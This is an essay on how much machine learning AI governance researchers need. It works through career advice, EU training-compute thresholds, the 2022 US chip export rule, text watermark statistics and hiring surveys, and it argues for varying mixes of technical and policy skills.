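# Machine learning for AI governance researchers: the advice to learn it, how much is enough, and the case for policy skills instead

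## What the advice says and how it has changed since 2017

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should make decisions about artificial intelligence. Many researchers in the field come from law, political science, economics or philosophy, and they work at universities, think tanks, government bodies and AI companies. Since at least 2017, career guides have advised them to also understand machine learning (ML), in which developers build software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The usual reasons are that researchers who understand the technology make fewer mistakes about it and that engineers take them more seriously. Others hold that the time is better spent on policy skills, meaning knowledge of law and institutions, clear writing, and the ability to build relationships and get proposals adopted.

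AI governance projects vary in how much ML they require. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London, describes its projects from the previous year in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One researcher compared what the same 100-megawatt data centre would cost in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Another estimated that, under a particular set of assumptions, AI help for would-be bioterrorists could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Others asked how a regulator should treat firms that modify somebody else's model. A good economist could do most of the data-centre comparison without knowing any ML, because it depends on energy and construction costs, but the question about modified models is hard even to state without knowing what modifying a model involves.

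The guides mostly recommend that policy people learn ML literacy, meaning enough about how developers build, train and test AI systems to follow technical claims and question them. This is much less than they would need to know to build such a system. Technical governance usually requires more ML knowledge, because it is technical work that serves policy, such as testing models or working out whether anyone could enforce a rule.

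### How developers make and release a language model

Much of the policy debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Leading models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To train a model, the developer collects text and splits it into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely. After this step is repeated over trillions of tokens, the model can write prose and computer code. Nobody wrote rules for these abilities, so even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

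Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the two halves of each step. Running the model costs about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments costs about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (Some models use only a part of their parameters on each token, and then N counts only that part.) Some regulations apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, and GovAI's researchers have forecast how many models will pass various thresholds of this kind through 2028.

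At this stage the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Example conversations teach it to respond as an assistant and to decline some requests. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Fine-tuning can cost a tiny fraction of the original training, so firms that can't afford to build a large model can still modify one.

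Before release, the developer runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether the model can find security flaws in software or give a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. Companies often publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies the model. The company then either keeps the model's parameters on its own computers and sells access, or publishes them. If it publishes them, it cannot take them back, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, including to stop it from refusing requests.

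### From engineers' courses to governance courses

In 2017 the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a long guide by Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage briefly argued that learning about AI helps a person separate hype from reality, know the state of the art, and think sensibly about where AI may go. Elsewhere he added that a researcher needs this knowledge to pick the right issues. He also advised working closely with technical experts to keep policy research tied to plausible scenarios, but warned that the experts disagree widely and that policy researchers should be critical observers in their own right. This warning is perhaps the guide's best argument for ML literacy, because if the experts agreed, a policy researcher could simply ask them.

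He proposed a fairly demanding programme. Newcomers could start with an online course, either Peter Norvig and Sebastian Thrun's or Andrew Ng's, and those with access to a university could take a class there. For a deeper grounding he listed two textbooks, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* and Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning*, though he noted that such heavy reading matters more for research than for practice. People moving from another policy field might consider a master's degree in AI. As a rough rule, he suggested that everyone read about three AI papers a week to follow events, learn the vocabulary and tell real AI news from fake.

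The goal was interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their research. Brundage's half-joking test was whether you could pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. This standard is lower than it may sound, since it doesn't require writing code or producing original results. But meeting it does require you to keep learning, because what people discuss at conferences changes every year.

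The guide listed AI as one field among several, alongside political science, law, economics, philosophy and security studies, and did not put ML ahead of the rest. Brundage advised readers to become familiar with many of these fields and expert in at least one, which could be any of them. He thought nothing could replace working in or near a government or a company for learning how policy gets made, because so much of that knowledge is never published. 80,000 Hours has since edited the page and now warns readers that it is probably out of date.

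80,000 Hours' newer list, *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, from April 2026, has 57 resources but no introductory ML course, ML textbook or set number of papers to read. It names three courses, all on governance or ethics: BlueDot Impact's on frontier AI governance, a Harvard curriculum by Joan O'Bryan, and one on ethics and society from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It suggests reading think-tank reports, rather than the AI papers Brundage prescribed, and writing a short summary of one and a response to it. It also includes US government strategies, policy hackathons, more than a dozen fellowships and later career advice by Brundage.

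The contents of the courses suggest that 80,000 Hours has not entirely dropped ML from its advice to policy people. The Center for AI Safety's course has a chapter on AI fundamentals, about sixty pages in print, which covers the types of machine learning, how deep learning works, and scaling laws (the regular way in which models improve with more data and compute). BlueDot's course has no such unit. Its opening unit, as outlined in BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, covers evaluating claims, system cards, and METR and Epoch, two organisations that measure what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing. This teaches a kind of ML literacy, but it starts from the documents a policy analyst will meet and omits the mechanics of training. The course takes about 40 hours, and BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* asks for no technical qualification, though it says some familiarity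 with AI capabilities and risks will help.

The list does not describe what O'Bryan's curriculum contains, and the title doesn't show whether it covers the technology, because university courses with "governance" in their names often teach some of it. The first learning objective of a Stanford course on AI governance is that students can explain how modern AI systems are trained, evaluated and deployed. Harvard Kennedy School's *DPI-685* is also meant to give students a working understanding of the technical foundations before it covers law and institutions.

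Part of the difference between 2017 and 2026 is genre. Brundage wrote a full career guide, while the 2026 list is a selection that doesn't claim to be complete, so the absence of a textbook from it means less. The available teaching has probably changed too. Brundage complained in 2017 that AI policy had no canonical textbook, and newcomers could most easily find structured teaching in courses designed for engineers. They can now take a course designed for policy people, which covers only the technical material its designers think they will use. Still, the technical entry level seems to have dropped. Anyone who finished Ng's course in 2017 would have worked through how training adjusts a parameter, but someone who picks BlueDot's course from the 2026 list may never do so.

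### What GovAI asks for

GovAI both trains and employs AI governance researchers, so we can use its selection criteria to check the career guides' advice. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* is a three-month post in London in which fellows carry out a research project of their choice. GovAI states that there are "no specific requirements", but it expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. The relevant fields it lists include public policy, political science, computer science, economics, biosecurity, China studies and risk management. GovAI says it looks for clear and even-handed research, useful expertise of any kind, good judgement about which questions to pursue, and openness to feedback.

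GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* repeats the wording and lists the stages of selection: a written application with a twenty-minute test of abstract reasoning, a paid work test, then an interview and references. It does not describe any stage as a test of ML, but this is only weak evidence about whether knowing ML helps applicants. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025, and fewer than one in two hundred led to a place. People who know no ML may apply, but the notices give no figure for how many successful applicants know some.

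GovAI teaches some of the technology to people already in policy jobs. It announced a part-time course for US government staff and think-tank researchers in autumn 2026, which runs for twelve weeks at about five hours a week. The course aims to give participants a "technically-informed understanding" of AI policy. The first two of its seven advertised topics are how developers make general-purpose AI systems and the inputs those systems need, including energy, chips and data centres. Participants read, discuss, write a memo or an op-ed and pass an oral exam, with no programming listed in the programme description.

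Two forum posts come somewhat closer to a recommendation. Both are by a writer who spent about six months' working time with GovAI on questions of talent. *Some talent needs in AI governance* reports conversations with a small number of people who were hiring at GovAI, the research group Rethink Priorities, think tanks and AI companies. It lists rough knowledge of how modern AI systems work among the useful skills for developing policy proposals, and mentions how developers train cutting-edge systems as something junior researchers could usefully know more about. It calls a background in science or engineering "definitely not necessary" for research, but recommends being comfortable with probability and statistics. The standard is slightly higher for work close to government, because an analyst there may have to learn quickly about semiconductors. The companion post, *Aptitudes for AI governance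 work*, describes rough knowledge of AI as important for much of the work on broad strategic questions.

Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI, gave guidance on both posts, but neither is a statement by the organisation, and the writer treats the remarks about junior researchers as anecdotal. They support knowing roughly how the systems work. None of these notices, course descriptions or posts includes advice for policy researchers to take an ML course or learn to code, so they are no basis for attributing that advice to GovAI.

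### Advice for lawyers and advice for engineers

People often confuse the advice to learn ML with the advice that technical people should move into policy. 80,000 Hours gave the second kind of advice in *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, a March 2024 article for readers who already know ML, computer hardware or information security. The article suggests that these readers may underrate what they could contribute to AI policy. In it, 80,000 Hours concedes that its enthusiasm for technical safety research had sometimes left them thinking that research was their main option. Experts working in Washington had told the organisation that even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in ML can be highly sought after in policy roles. The article adds that experience in law, communications or international coordination is also valuable, and recommends fellowships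 where technical people can learn the policy skills they lack.

The advice has since become firmer. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Technical governance*, says that policy work is badly short of people with quantitative backgrounds.

The 2024 article also refers readers to Lennart Heim, an adjunct fellow at GovAI, for more on why technical skills are useful in governance. Heim's endorsement of these skills does not amount to advising a lawyer to learn them.

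Brundage's 2017 guide kept the two messages separate. It has one passage for people moving from AI into policy, whose technical background he called a rare asset that they must combine with policy expertise, and another for people moving from policy into AI, whom he advised to take the courses. The distinction matters because evidence for one message is weak evidence for the other. If Washington offices compete for computer science graduates, they are short of people with several years of technical training, and a lawyer who has taken a forty-hour online course does not fill that gap. A good supply of engineers in policy might even weaken the lawyer's reason to study ML, since the lawyer could ask one of them. But the lawyer would still have to know enough to ask the right question and to notice when the answer does not settle it. Whether a modest amount of ML is worth a policy researcher's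 time therefore depends on what it changes in the researcher's own analysis, and demand for engineers is weak evidence of that.

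## What technical knowledge changes in a policy analysis

The two usual reasons for learning ML are accuracy and credibility with engineers. Accuracy is easier to test, because we can take real policy questions and ask what a careful reader who knows no ML would get wrong, and how much that reader would have to learn to correct the mistakes. Credibility is harder to test because few people have recorded why engineers did or didn't listen to somebody.

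### Training compute and the EU thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate a model's training compute. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

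Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The usual formula gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is below the threshold. If the developer uses 30 trillion tokens instead, the total doubles to 1.26 × 10²⁵ and crosses it. A reader who thinks of a model's size as its number of parameters would expect both versions to fall under the same rules.

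Now suppose that another firm fine-tunes the 15-trillion-token model on 100 million tokens. This takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the compute used in the original training. Companies outside the richest few can therefore change how a leading model behaves, and an analyst who doesn't know this could easily conclude that rules for those few are enough.

Under a Commission rule, a firm that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is fixed at a third of 10²³ FLOP. The thresholds for our 70-billion-parameter model are as follows.

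| | Tokens | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning in the example | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Modifier becomes a provider, original compute unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Modifier becomes a provider, original compute known | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 24 trillion | 10²⁵ |

The difference between the second and third rows could matter to a lawyer. If nobody can estimate the original compute, a firm that trains the model further on 100 billion tokens counts as a provider. It then has to document its changes and publish a summary of its data. If the firm's lawyer can find the number of parameters and tokens, they can show with one multiplication that the firm is far below the real threshold. The firm's engineers could do the same calculation, but somebody has to notice that it matters.

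An analyst who assumed that the rule covers dangerous modifications would also be mostly wrong. The Commission wants to identify modifications that significantly change what a model can do or the risk it poses, and it uses compute as a rough indicator. But a firm can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with very little compute. The fine-tuning in the example uses 1/50,000 of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rule, and presents this as a way to protect innovation. That aim is reasonable, because a low threshold would burden many small firms with harmless products, and a person who removes safeguards to do harm is unlikely to comply with the rule anyway.

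The formula fails in several situations. The Commission offers it only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them on each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who puts the full trillion into the formula gets 9 × 10²⁵ and wrongly concludes that the training compute was nine times the threshold.

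Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an undercount, because the model generates much of its own training material. The Commission wants developers to count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten, generating the answers takes 2 × 100 = 200 operations per parameter for each token of an answer's length, and training takes 6 × 10 = 60. Someone who applies the formula only to the ten answers counts 60 of the 260 operations.

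The 10²⁵ threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses after release. Developers now get better answers by having models write out long reasoning first, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about a hundred times as much computation as 500. Developers who use a larger model's outputs to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation, don't have to count the larger model's training either. Two models with the same official training compute can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

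The basic formula takes perhaps an hour to learn. The exceptions take longer, and they change as developers change their methods. Someone who has learned only the formula may make worse mistakes than someone who asks an engineer.

Some of the dispute about the threshold isn't technical. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An analyst who knows the formula can work out which models a new threshold would cover, but still has to judge how much regulation a French start-up should bear.

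*Techies Wanted*, a forum post that encourages technical people to enter policy, tells of an influential policymaker who did not know how little compute fine-tuning takes. On learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restrictions on the open release of some models. The story deserves little weight as evidence, because it is second-hand and anonymous and comes from a post arguing that policy needs more technical people. It is plausible, though, because the safeguards on a published model are easy to remove when fine-tuning takes so little compute. The same fact could also lead someone to oppose restrictions, since small firms and universities benefit from it too.

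The author also knew of influential policymakers who did not know what "open sourcing" meant or that many AI companies were trying to build agents. A short briefing could fill either gap.

### The 2022 chip rule and Nvidia's A800

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train large AI models, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, published the rule as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule put the chips in a new category, 3A090.

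A chip fell into this category if it could exchange data with other chips, not counting certain memory chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more (the law firm Covington, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2022) and perform at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (eeNews Europe, *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*).

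Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and otherwise seems to have matched the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters (via The Express Tribune) that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Nvidia reported in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that sales of "alternative products" in China had largely made up for the revenue it lost to new export restrictions that quarter.

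A lawyer with no technical training could have seen the weakness in the drafting. If a rule covers only products that meet two conditions, a manufacturer can escape it by making a product that fails one. But the lawyer could not have said how much worse the A800 would be for training AI, and the rule's success depended on that. The obvious guess is that a chip with a link one third slower trains models about one third more slowly.

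This guess is probably far too high. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step, so the bureau had a good reason to look at link speed. But the chips also spend time calculating. Suppose that calculation takes 80% of each step on the A100 and exchanging data takes 20%. On the A800 the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so the step takes 80 + 30 = 110% of the original time. The real shares depend on the model and the data centre. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate while the data is moving. The bureau itself came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

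A year after the first rule, the bureau dropped the condition on link speed and kept the one on processing (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It also added a condition on performance density, to stop companies from buying larger numbers of weaker chips instead. A chip's processing score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, so the old threshold of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second is a score of 4,800. Performance density is this score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres.

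For example, a data-centre chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 mm² has a density of 6.0. This is above the new density limit of 5.92, so the chip needs a regular licence even though its score is only half the 4,800 limit. An older design that needs 800 mm² for the same score has a density of 3.0 and qualifies for a lighter procedure. Officials said the density threshold would cover Nvidia's A800 and the similar H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

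The knowledge that would have helped here is more advanced than the compute formula and mostly concerns hardware. Introductory ML courses usually cover how a model learns but not much about how engineers divide the work across a data centre, so a policy researcher who had taken one might have made the same wrong guess.

Haste may explain the loophole better than ignorance in government does. In the corrected rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau says it consulted its technical advisory committees before the 2022 rule but had to act quickly for national security reasons. It then worked extensively with the committees to revise the chip parameters. I think the case supports giving engineers time to look for ways around a draft more than it supports teaching ML to the people who write it. An outside policy researcher could still have helped by asking an engineer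 how good a chip could be while meeting only one of the rule's two conditions.

### Watermarks on AI output

Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio. The Commission wants the transparency rules to reduce deception and help users identify AI content, and more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also applies the duty to text and requires the marks to be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, so a lawyer who advises on this duty has to know what is feasible.

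The simplest mark is metadata, a record of the file's origin that travels with it. Metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot of an image doesn't include it. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. One well-known method for text changes how the system picks the next token. Before each choice, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens. In human text about half should be green. The checker measures how far a text departs from this with

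z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. If 150 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 7, which practically never happens by luck.

Short texts provide weaker evidence. If 15 of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 2.2, and about one human text in fifty would have that many by chance. A teacher who treated that score as proof and checked 500 honest short answers would wrongly accuse about ten students. The method also works less well on predictable text, such as a famous quotation, because the system can't favour green tokens when only one token fits.

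Rewording weakens the mark as well. If someone has another program paraphrase the 200-token text and only a quarter of the excess green tokens survive, z falls to about 1.8. Roughly one human text in 25 would score that high, so the score is only weak evidence of a watermark. How often marks survive depends on the method, the kind of content and the editing, so a survival percentage is hard to interpret without these details.

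A policy reader could easily make the more basic mistake of assuming that a person wrote any text without a watermark. The program that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave that program out. Watermarks can therefore help users recognise content from companies that cooperate, but they do much less against a person who is determined to deceive. The Commission's two aims for its rules need separate assessments.

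To understand all this, a policy researcher needs to know some introductory statistics and that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but doesn't need to know how to code.

### Policy documents and available methods

In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel and colleagues (2024) surveyed policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China, worked out what technical methods the proposed actions would need, and compared these with the methods that existed. They found significant gaps between what governments wanted to do and the tools available. They called for more technical research to close these gaps and more technical expertise inside governing institutions.

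This is better evidence than a single anecdote because it draws on official documents from several governments. But it is a position paper written to highlight mismatches, so it doesn't show how common they are. Institutions could also meet the call for expertise by hiring engineers. And some of the gaps would remain even if every official understood ML perfectly, because nobody had yet invented the methods needed to close them.

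Some of these gaps have since delayed the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow to comply with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Writing standards also involves a lot of negotiation, so the delay isn't due to technical gaps alone. In its 2025 guidelines the Commission also acknowledged that the field of outside evaluators for general-purpose models was still developing and that evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods.

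### Evidence on the effect of training

The support for the advice to learn machine learning consists of cases and testimony. No study appears to have measured whether technical training improves policy work, for legislative staff or anyone else. A course with more applicants than places could run one fairly cheaply. It could allocate places by lottery, ask all applicants to write a memo on the same proposal some months later, and have engineers mark the memos for errors without knowing who took the course.

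The cases are a biased sample, since people remember the policies that went wrong. We can learn little from them about how often analysts who know no ML get things right, perhaps with a colleague checking their drafts. The corrections in the compute and watermarking cases are also short enough to fit in a briefing, which supports the view that reading a few papers is enough.

There is even less evidence about credibility. One relevant exchange is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 correction, which summarised public comments on the 2022 chip rule. A commenter who had dealt with the bureau soon after publication wrote that it did not seem ready to advise the public on its own rule. The bureau replied that it had held a public briefing, published answers to common questions and trained the staff who spoke to the public. The commenter clearly cared whether officials understood what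 they had written. But the rule combined chip specifications with dense export law, and another commenter thought only a small group of experts in both could fully understand it. An official who had learned only about the chips would still have struggled to answer the public's questions.

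## How much machine learning to learn, and when policy skills should come first

A policy reader could learn the corrections in the compute and watermarking cases in a few hours, but the chip case required an engineer. Researchers therefore have to decide how much ML to learn. It helps to define the goal by what they can do with the knowledge, because two people can finish the same course with very different abilities.

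### Four levels of knowledge

The lowest useful level is using the vocabulary correctly. Someone at this level knows that fine-tuning differs from training a model from scratch, and that a company that publishes a model's parameters gives up more control than one that sells access. They can notice when a bill's drafters have confused these concepts. A person who reads policy documents for a living can probably reach this level in ten or twenty hours.

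A step up is following a paper or an evaluation report well enough to criticise it. Suppose a company reports that its new model completed 12 of 20 hacking tasks and its old model completed 9. The success rates are 60% and 45%, which looks like a large improvement. But if we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. That is slightly more than the difference itself, so the results are weak evidence that the new model is better. A careful reader would also ask who chose the tasks, what tools the models had and how many attempts they got. This takes some statistics but no programming. Someone who could pass Brundage's 2017 conference test would be at about this level.

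Running a small experiment used to require a fair amount of coding. *Tools, craft and career*, a 2026 Regulate Tech podcast episode, recommends learning to read code and letting language models write most of it. It also suggests downloading a small free model and running the same prompt hundreds of times to see how much the answers vary. A policy researcher could use this method to measure how often a model refuses a request and whether rewording the request changes the rate. The researcher still has to know whether the code tests the right thing. MATS Research, which runs fellowships in AI safety, heard from AI companies in late 2025 that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, while experienced ones notice when it is badly designed. A lawyer running a first experiment is likely to make the same mistake as the junior engineers.

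Original technical work, such as designing a new evaluation or working out whether a chip could report its activity without its owner tampering with the report, is much harder and usually takes years of training. Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* gives the example of asking how good decentralised training (training spread over many smaller groups of computers) will get. The answer matters for any rule that relies on finding large data centres. Researchers can't just hand the question to an outside engineer, because deciding exactly what to ask is part of the work.

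### What different roles require

80,000 Hours published career reviews in 2026 for US government policy, policy research and technical governance. It does not use these four levels, so the match below is approximate.

| Role | ML to aim for | What else matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government policy staff | Correct vocabulary, and enough reading to question a claim | Institutions and relationships |
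| Researcher on a legal, economic or political question | Following an evaluation report | Research experience and writing |
| Technical adviser to officials | Following papers, often some programming | Explaining things to non-specialists |
| Researcher on a technical question | A small experiment at least, often original work | Choosing questions that matter to policy |

For government work, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* calls for enough fluency to engage seriously with the technology, but far less than frontier research requires. It gives political and relationship-building skills equal weight with subject knowledge, because politicians have no time to become experts and rely on people they trust. Someone trying to enter a new part of Washington might have 20 to 30 introductory conversations, which could easily take as many hours as a short ML course. But 80,000 Hours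 also thinks a job in industry or technical research is often worth more than a generic policy background, because it shows that a candidate understands AI. A policy graduate competing with many others may therefore gain more from ML than the emphasis on relationships suggests.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* describes previous research experience as the most important qualification. The core skills are finding questions that matter, writing clearly for the right audience, making decisions with limited information and using criticism. Researchers need technical research skills if their questions are technical. Others can bring deep knowledge of administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity, but they still need to know about recent developments in AI.

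The requirements for technical governance are higher. 80,000 Hours wants people who can follow ML papers, program and explain technical ideas to officials, though it says people with substantial skills in another relevant area can do some of these jobs with much less technical depth. It also says that advising government takes less expertise than many people imagine. That may well be true, but 80,000 Hours is trying to encourage applicants and gives no figures for how much people in these jobs know about ML.

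### The return on further study

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), made the case for continuing to study ML indefinitely in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (2020), when he had worked on OpenAI's policy team for about five months. Asked how much ML was too much for policy work, he found it "hard to imagine it ever being too much". He thought the returns were roughly linear, which would make the thousandth hour about as useful as the first, and he expected never to know enough because the field moved faster than he could learn it. He said much the same about other skills, and listed eleven law-school subjects that had been useful to him.

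His job probably explains part of this. O'Keefe passed on a note from his manager, Jack Clark, who wrote that technical familiarity was a prerequisite on the team because its members worked on projects with technical staff. A policy researcher in such a job can use new ML knowledge almost at once, while a legal academic who rarely meets an engineer has fewer chances to use it.

Brundage (2024), who by then managed a team at OpenAI, expected diminishing returns from learning technical skills. He dislikes the label "non-technical" because being technical involves several skills, some of which engineers lack. His list includes mathematics, coding, fluency in the jargon, knowing who is working on what, and understanding the research literature. Someone starting from zero in one of these will probably gain a lot from the basics. For coding, he suggests knowing some Python and being able to install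 something from the command line or connect to a model through its API.

The skill Brundage ranks highest is an intuitive understanding of what current systems can do, which people get by experimenting with many of them. This takes few resources and helps an outsider notice a new problem in time to influence a decision. But it is not enough by itself, because a person could use a chatbot every day for a year without learning how little compute fine-tuning takes or how the EU counts training compute.

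Jamie B, a former ML engineer who was moving into governance, is the most sceptical about courses. In a short forum post, he wrote that an online ML course might be enjoyable but would not make anyone better at governance. He thinks it is more useful to know how AI companies train, test and deploy models, how their engineers think and where those engineers get their news. To learn this, he recommends befriending a few ML engineers and asking about their work, or taking a job at an AI company, which demands more but teaches more. He also thinks policy people should understand technical terms in slightly more than a superficial way. For watermarking, for example, he thinks a few papers are enough to learn what the methods do and how reliable they are.

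Jamie B says he does not justify many of his claims. His view carries some weight because he knows what a course contains, but someone who learned the basics long ago can easily forget how confusing an evaluation report was without them. His advice is also easier to follow for people who live near AI companies. A civil servant in a small country may find it much easier to take a course than to befriend an engineer at a leading lab.

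All three want policy people to know something about how AI systems work. They differ on whether the hours after that are better spent on ML or on something else. If returns on ML and policy skills were both exactly linear, a person should put every hour into whichever paid more per hour. O'Keefe clearly didn't do this, since he kept studying several subjects. With diminishing returns it makes sense to mix them. Suppose that the value of a skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and that policy skills are worth twice as much as ML for the same hours. Someone who starts from zero in both, and spends m of 100 hours on ML, gets a total value of

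√m + 2√(100 − m)

which is highest when m = 20. So even a person who values policy skills twice as highly should spend a fifth of the time on ML. If the same person already has 400 hours of policy study behind them, the second term becomes 2√(500 − m) and the best choice is to spend all 100 hours on ML. The numbers are invented, but they show why an experienced lawyer and a new graduate can agree about which skill matters more and still need different advice.

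### What people who hire ask for

All the organisations in Clarke's small set of hiring interviews wanted researchers who could develop concrete policy proposals. He meant proposals that name the office that should act, the legal authority it should use, the regulation it should make, the technical details and what could go wrong. Few people can write one, because it requires judging whether a policy is a good idea overall and knowing how an institution would carry it out.

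Some interviewees told Clarke that junior researchers underrate knowing a lot of facts. These include how developers train leading systems, how institutions make decisions, how the US regulated cybersecurity, and what competition, privacy and product-safety laws say. Others thought weak writing held people back, and Clarke adds that writing is easier to improve than reasoning. Some juniors struggled to break a complex question into useful parts. Several spent too much effort learning which organisation was working on what, something a new employee can pick up quickly.

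So these employers wanted both better writing and a rough knowledge of how AI is trained, but the interviews don't show which they would choose if they had to. Clarke notes that the interviewees did not necessarily endorse his lists of skills.

Interviewees in a newer study put more weight on policy. MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, with fewer interviews on governance than on technical research. For governance roles, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. Interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government. They also wanted candidates who could explain technical issues in meetings and memos, work with people who disagree with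 them and accept partial wins.

What organisations find lacking in candidates depends partly on who applies. An organisation with many engineers applying will notice that its candidates don't understand Congress, while one with many political scientists applying may notice that they don't know how developers train a model. It therefore helps readers to consider which group they resemble before taking either complaint as advice.

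### Arguments for putting policy skills first

Good technical knowledge often fails to settle a political dispute. *Technologists vs. Policy Makers* (Schneier, 2020) describes a meeting that Schneier and other technologists had with Ed Markey, then a House member, about the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip designed to let the government read protected messages. Markey was among the best-informed politicians on the subject and opposed forcing companies to use the chip, but he still wanted the technologists to reach a compromise with the FBI. This startled them because they thought having the right answer was enough. Schneier concluded that technologists want solutions while policymakers want consensus. Knowing what Markey needed from them might have helped his group at that meeting, whereas more knowledge of encryption would not have.

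Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that the US government has handed too much of AI policy to technical experts. By his count, which treats Silicon Valley executives as technical, only four of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee had non-technical backgrounds. AI affects medicine, work, education and copyright, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone an authority on any of these.

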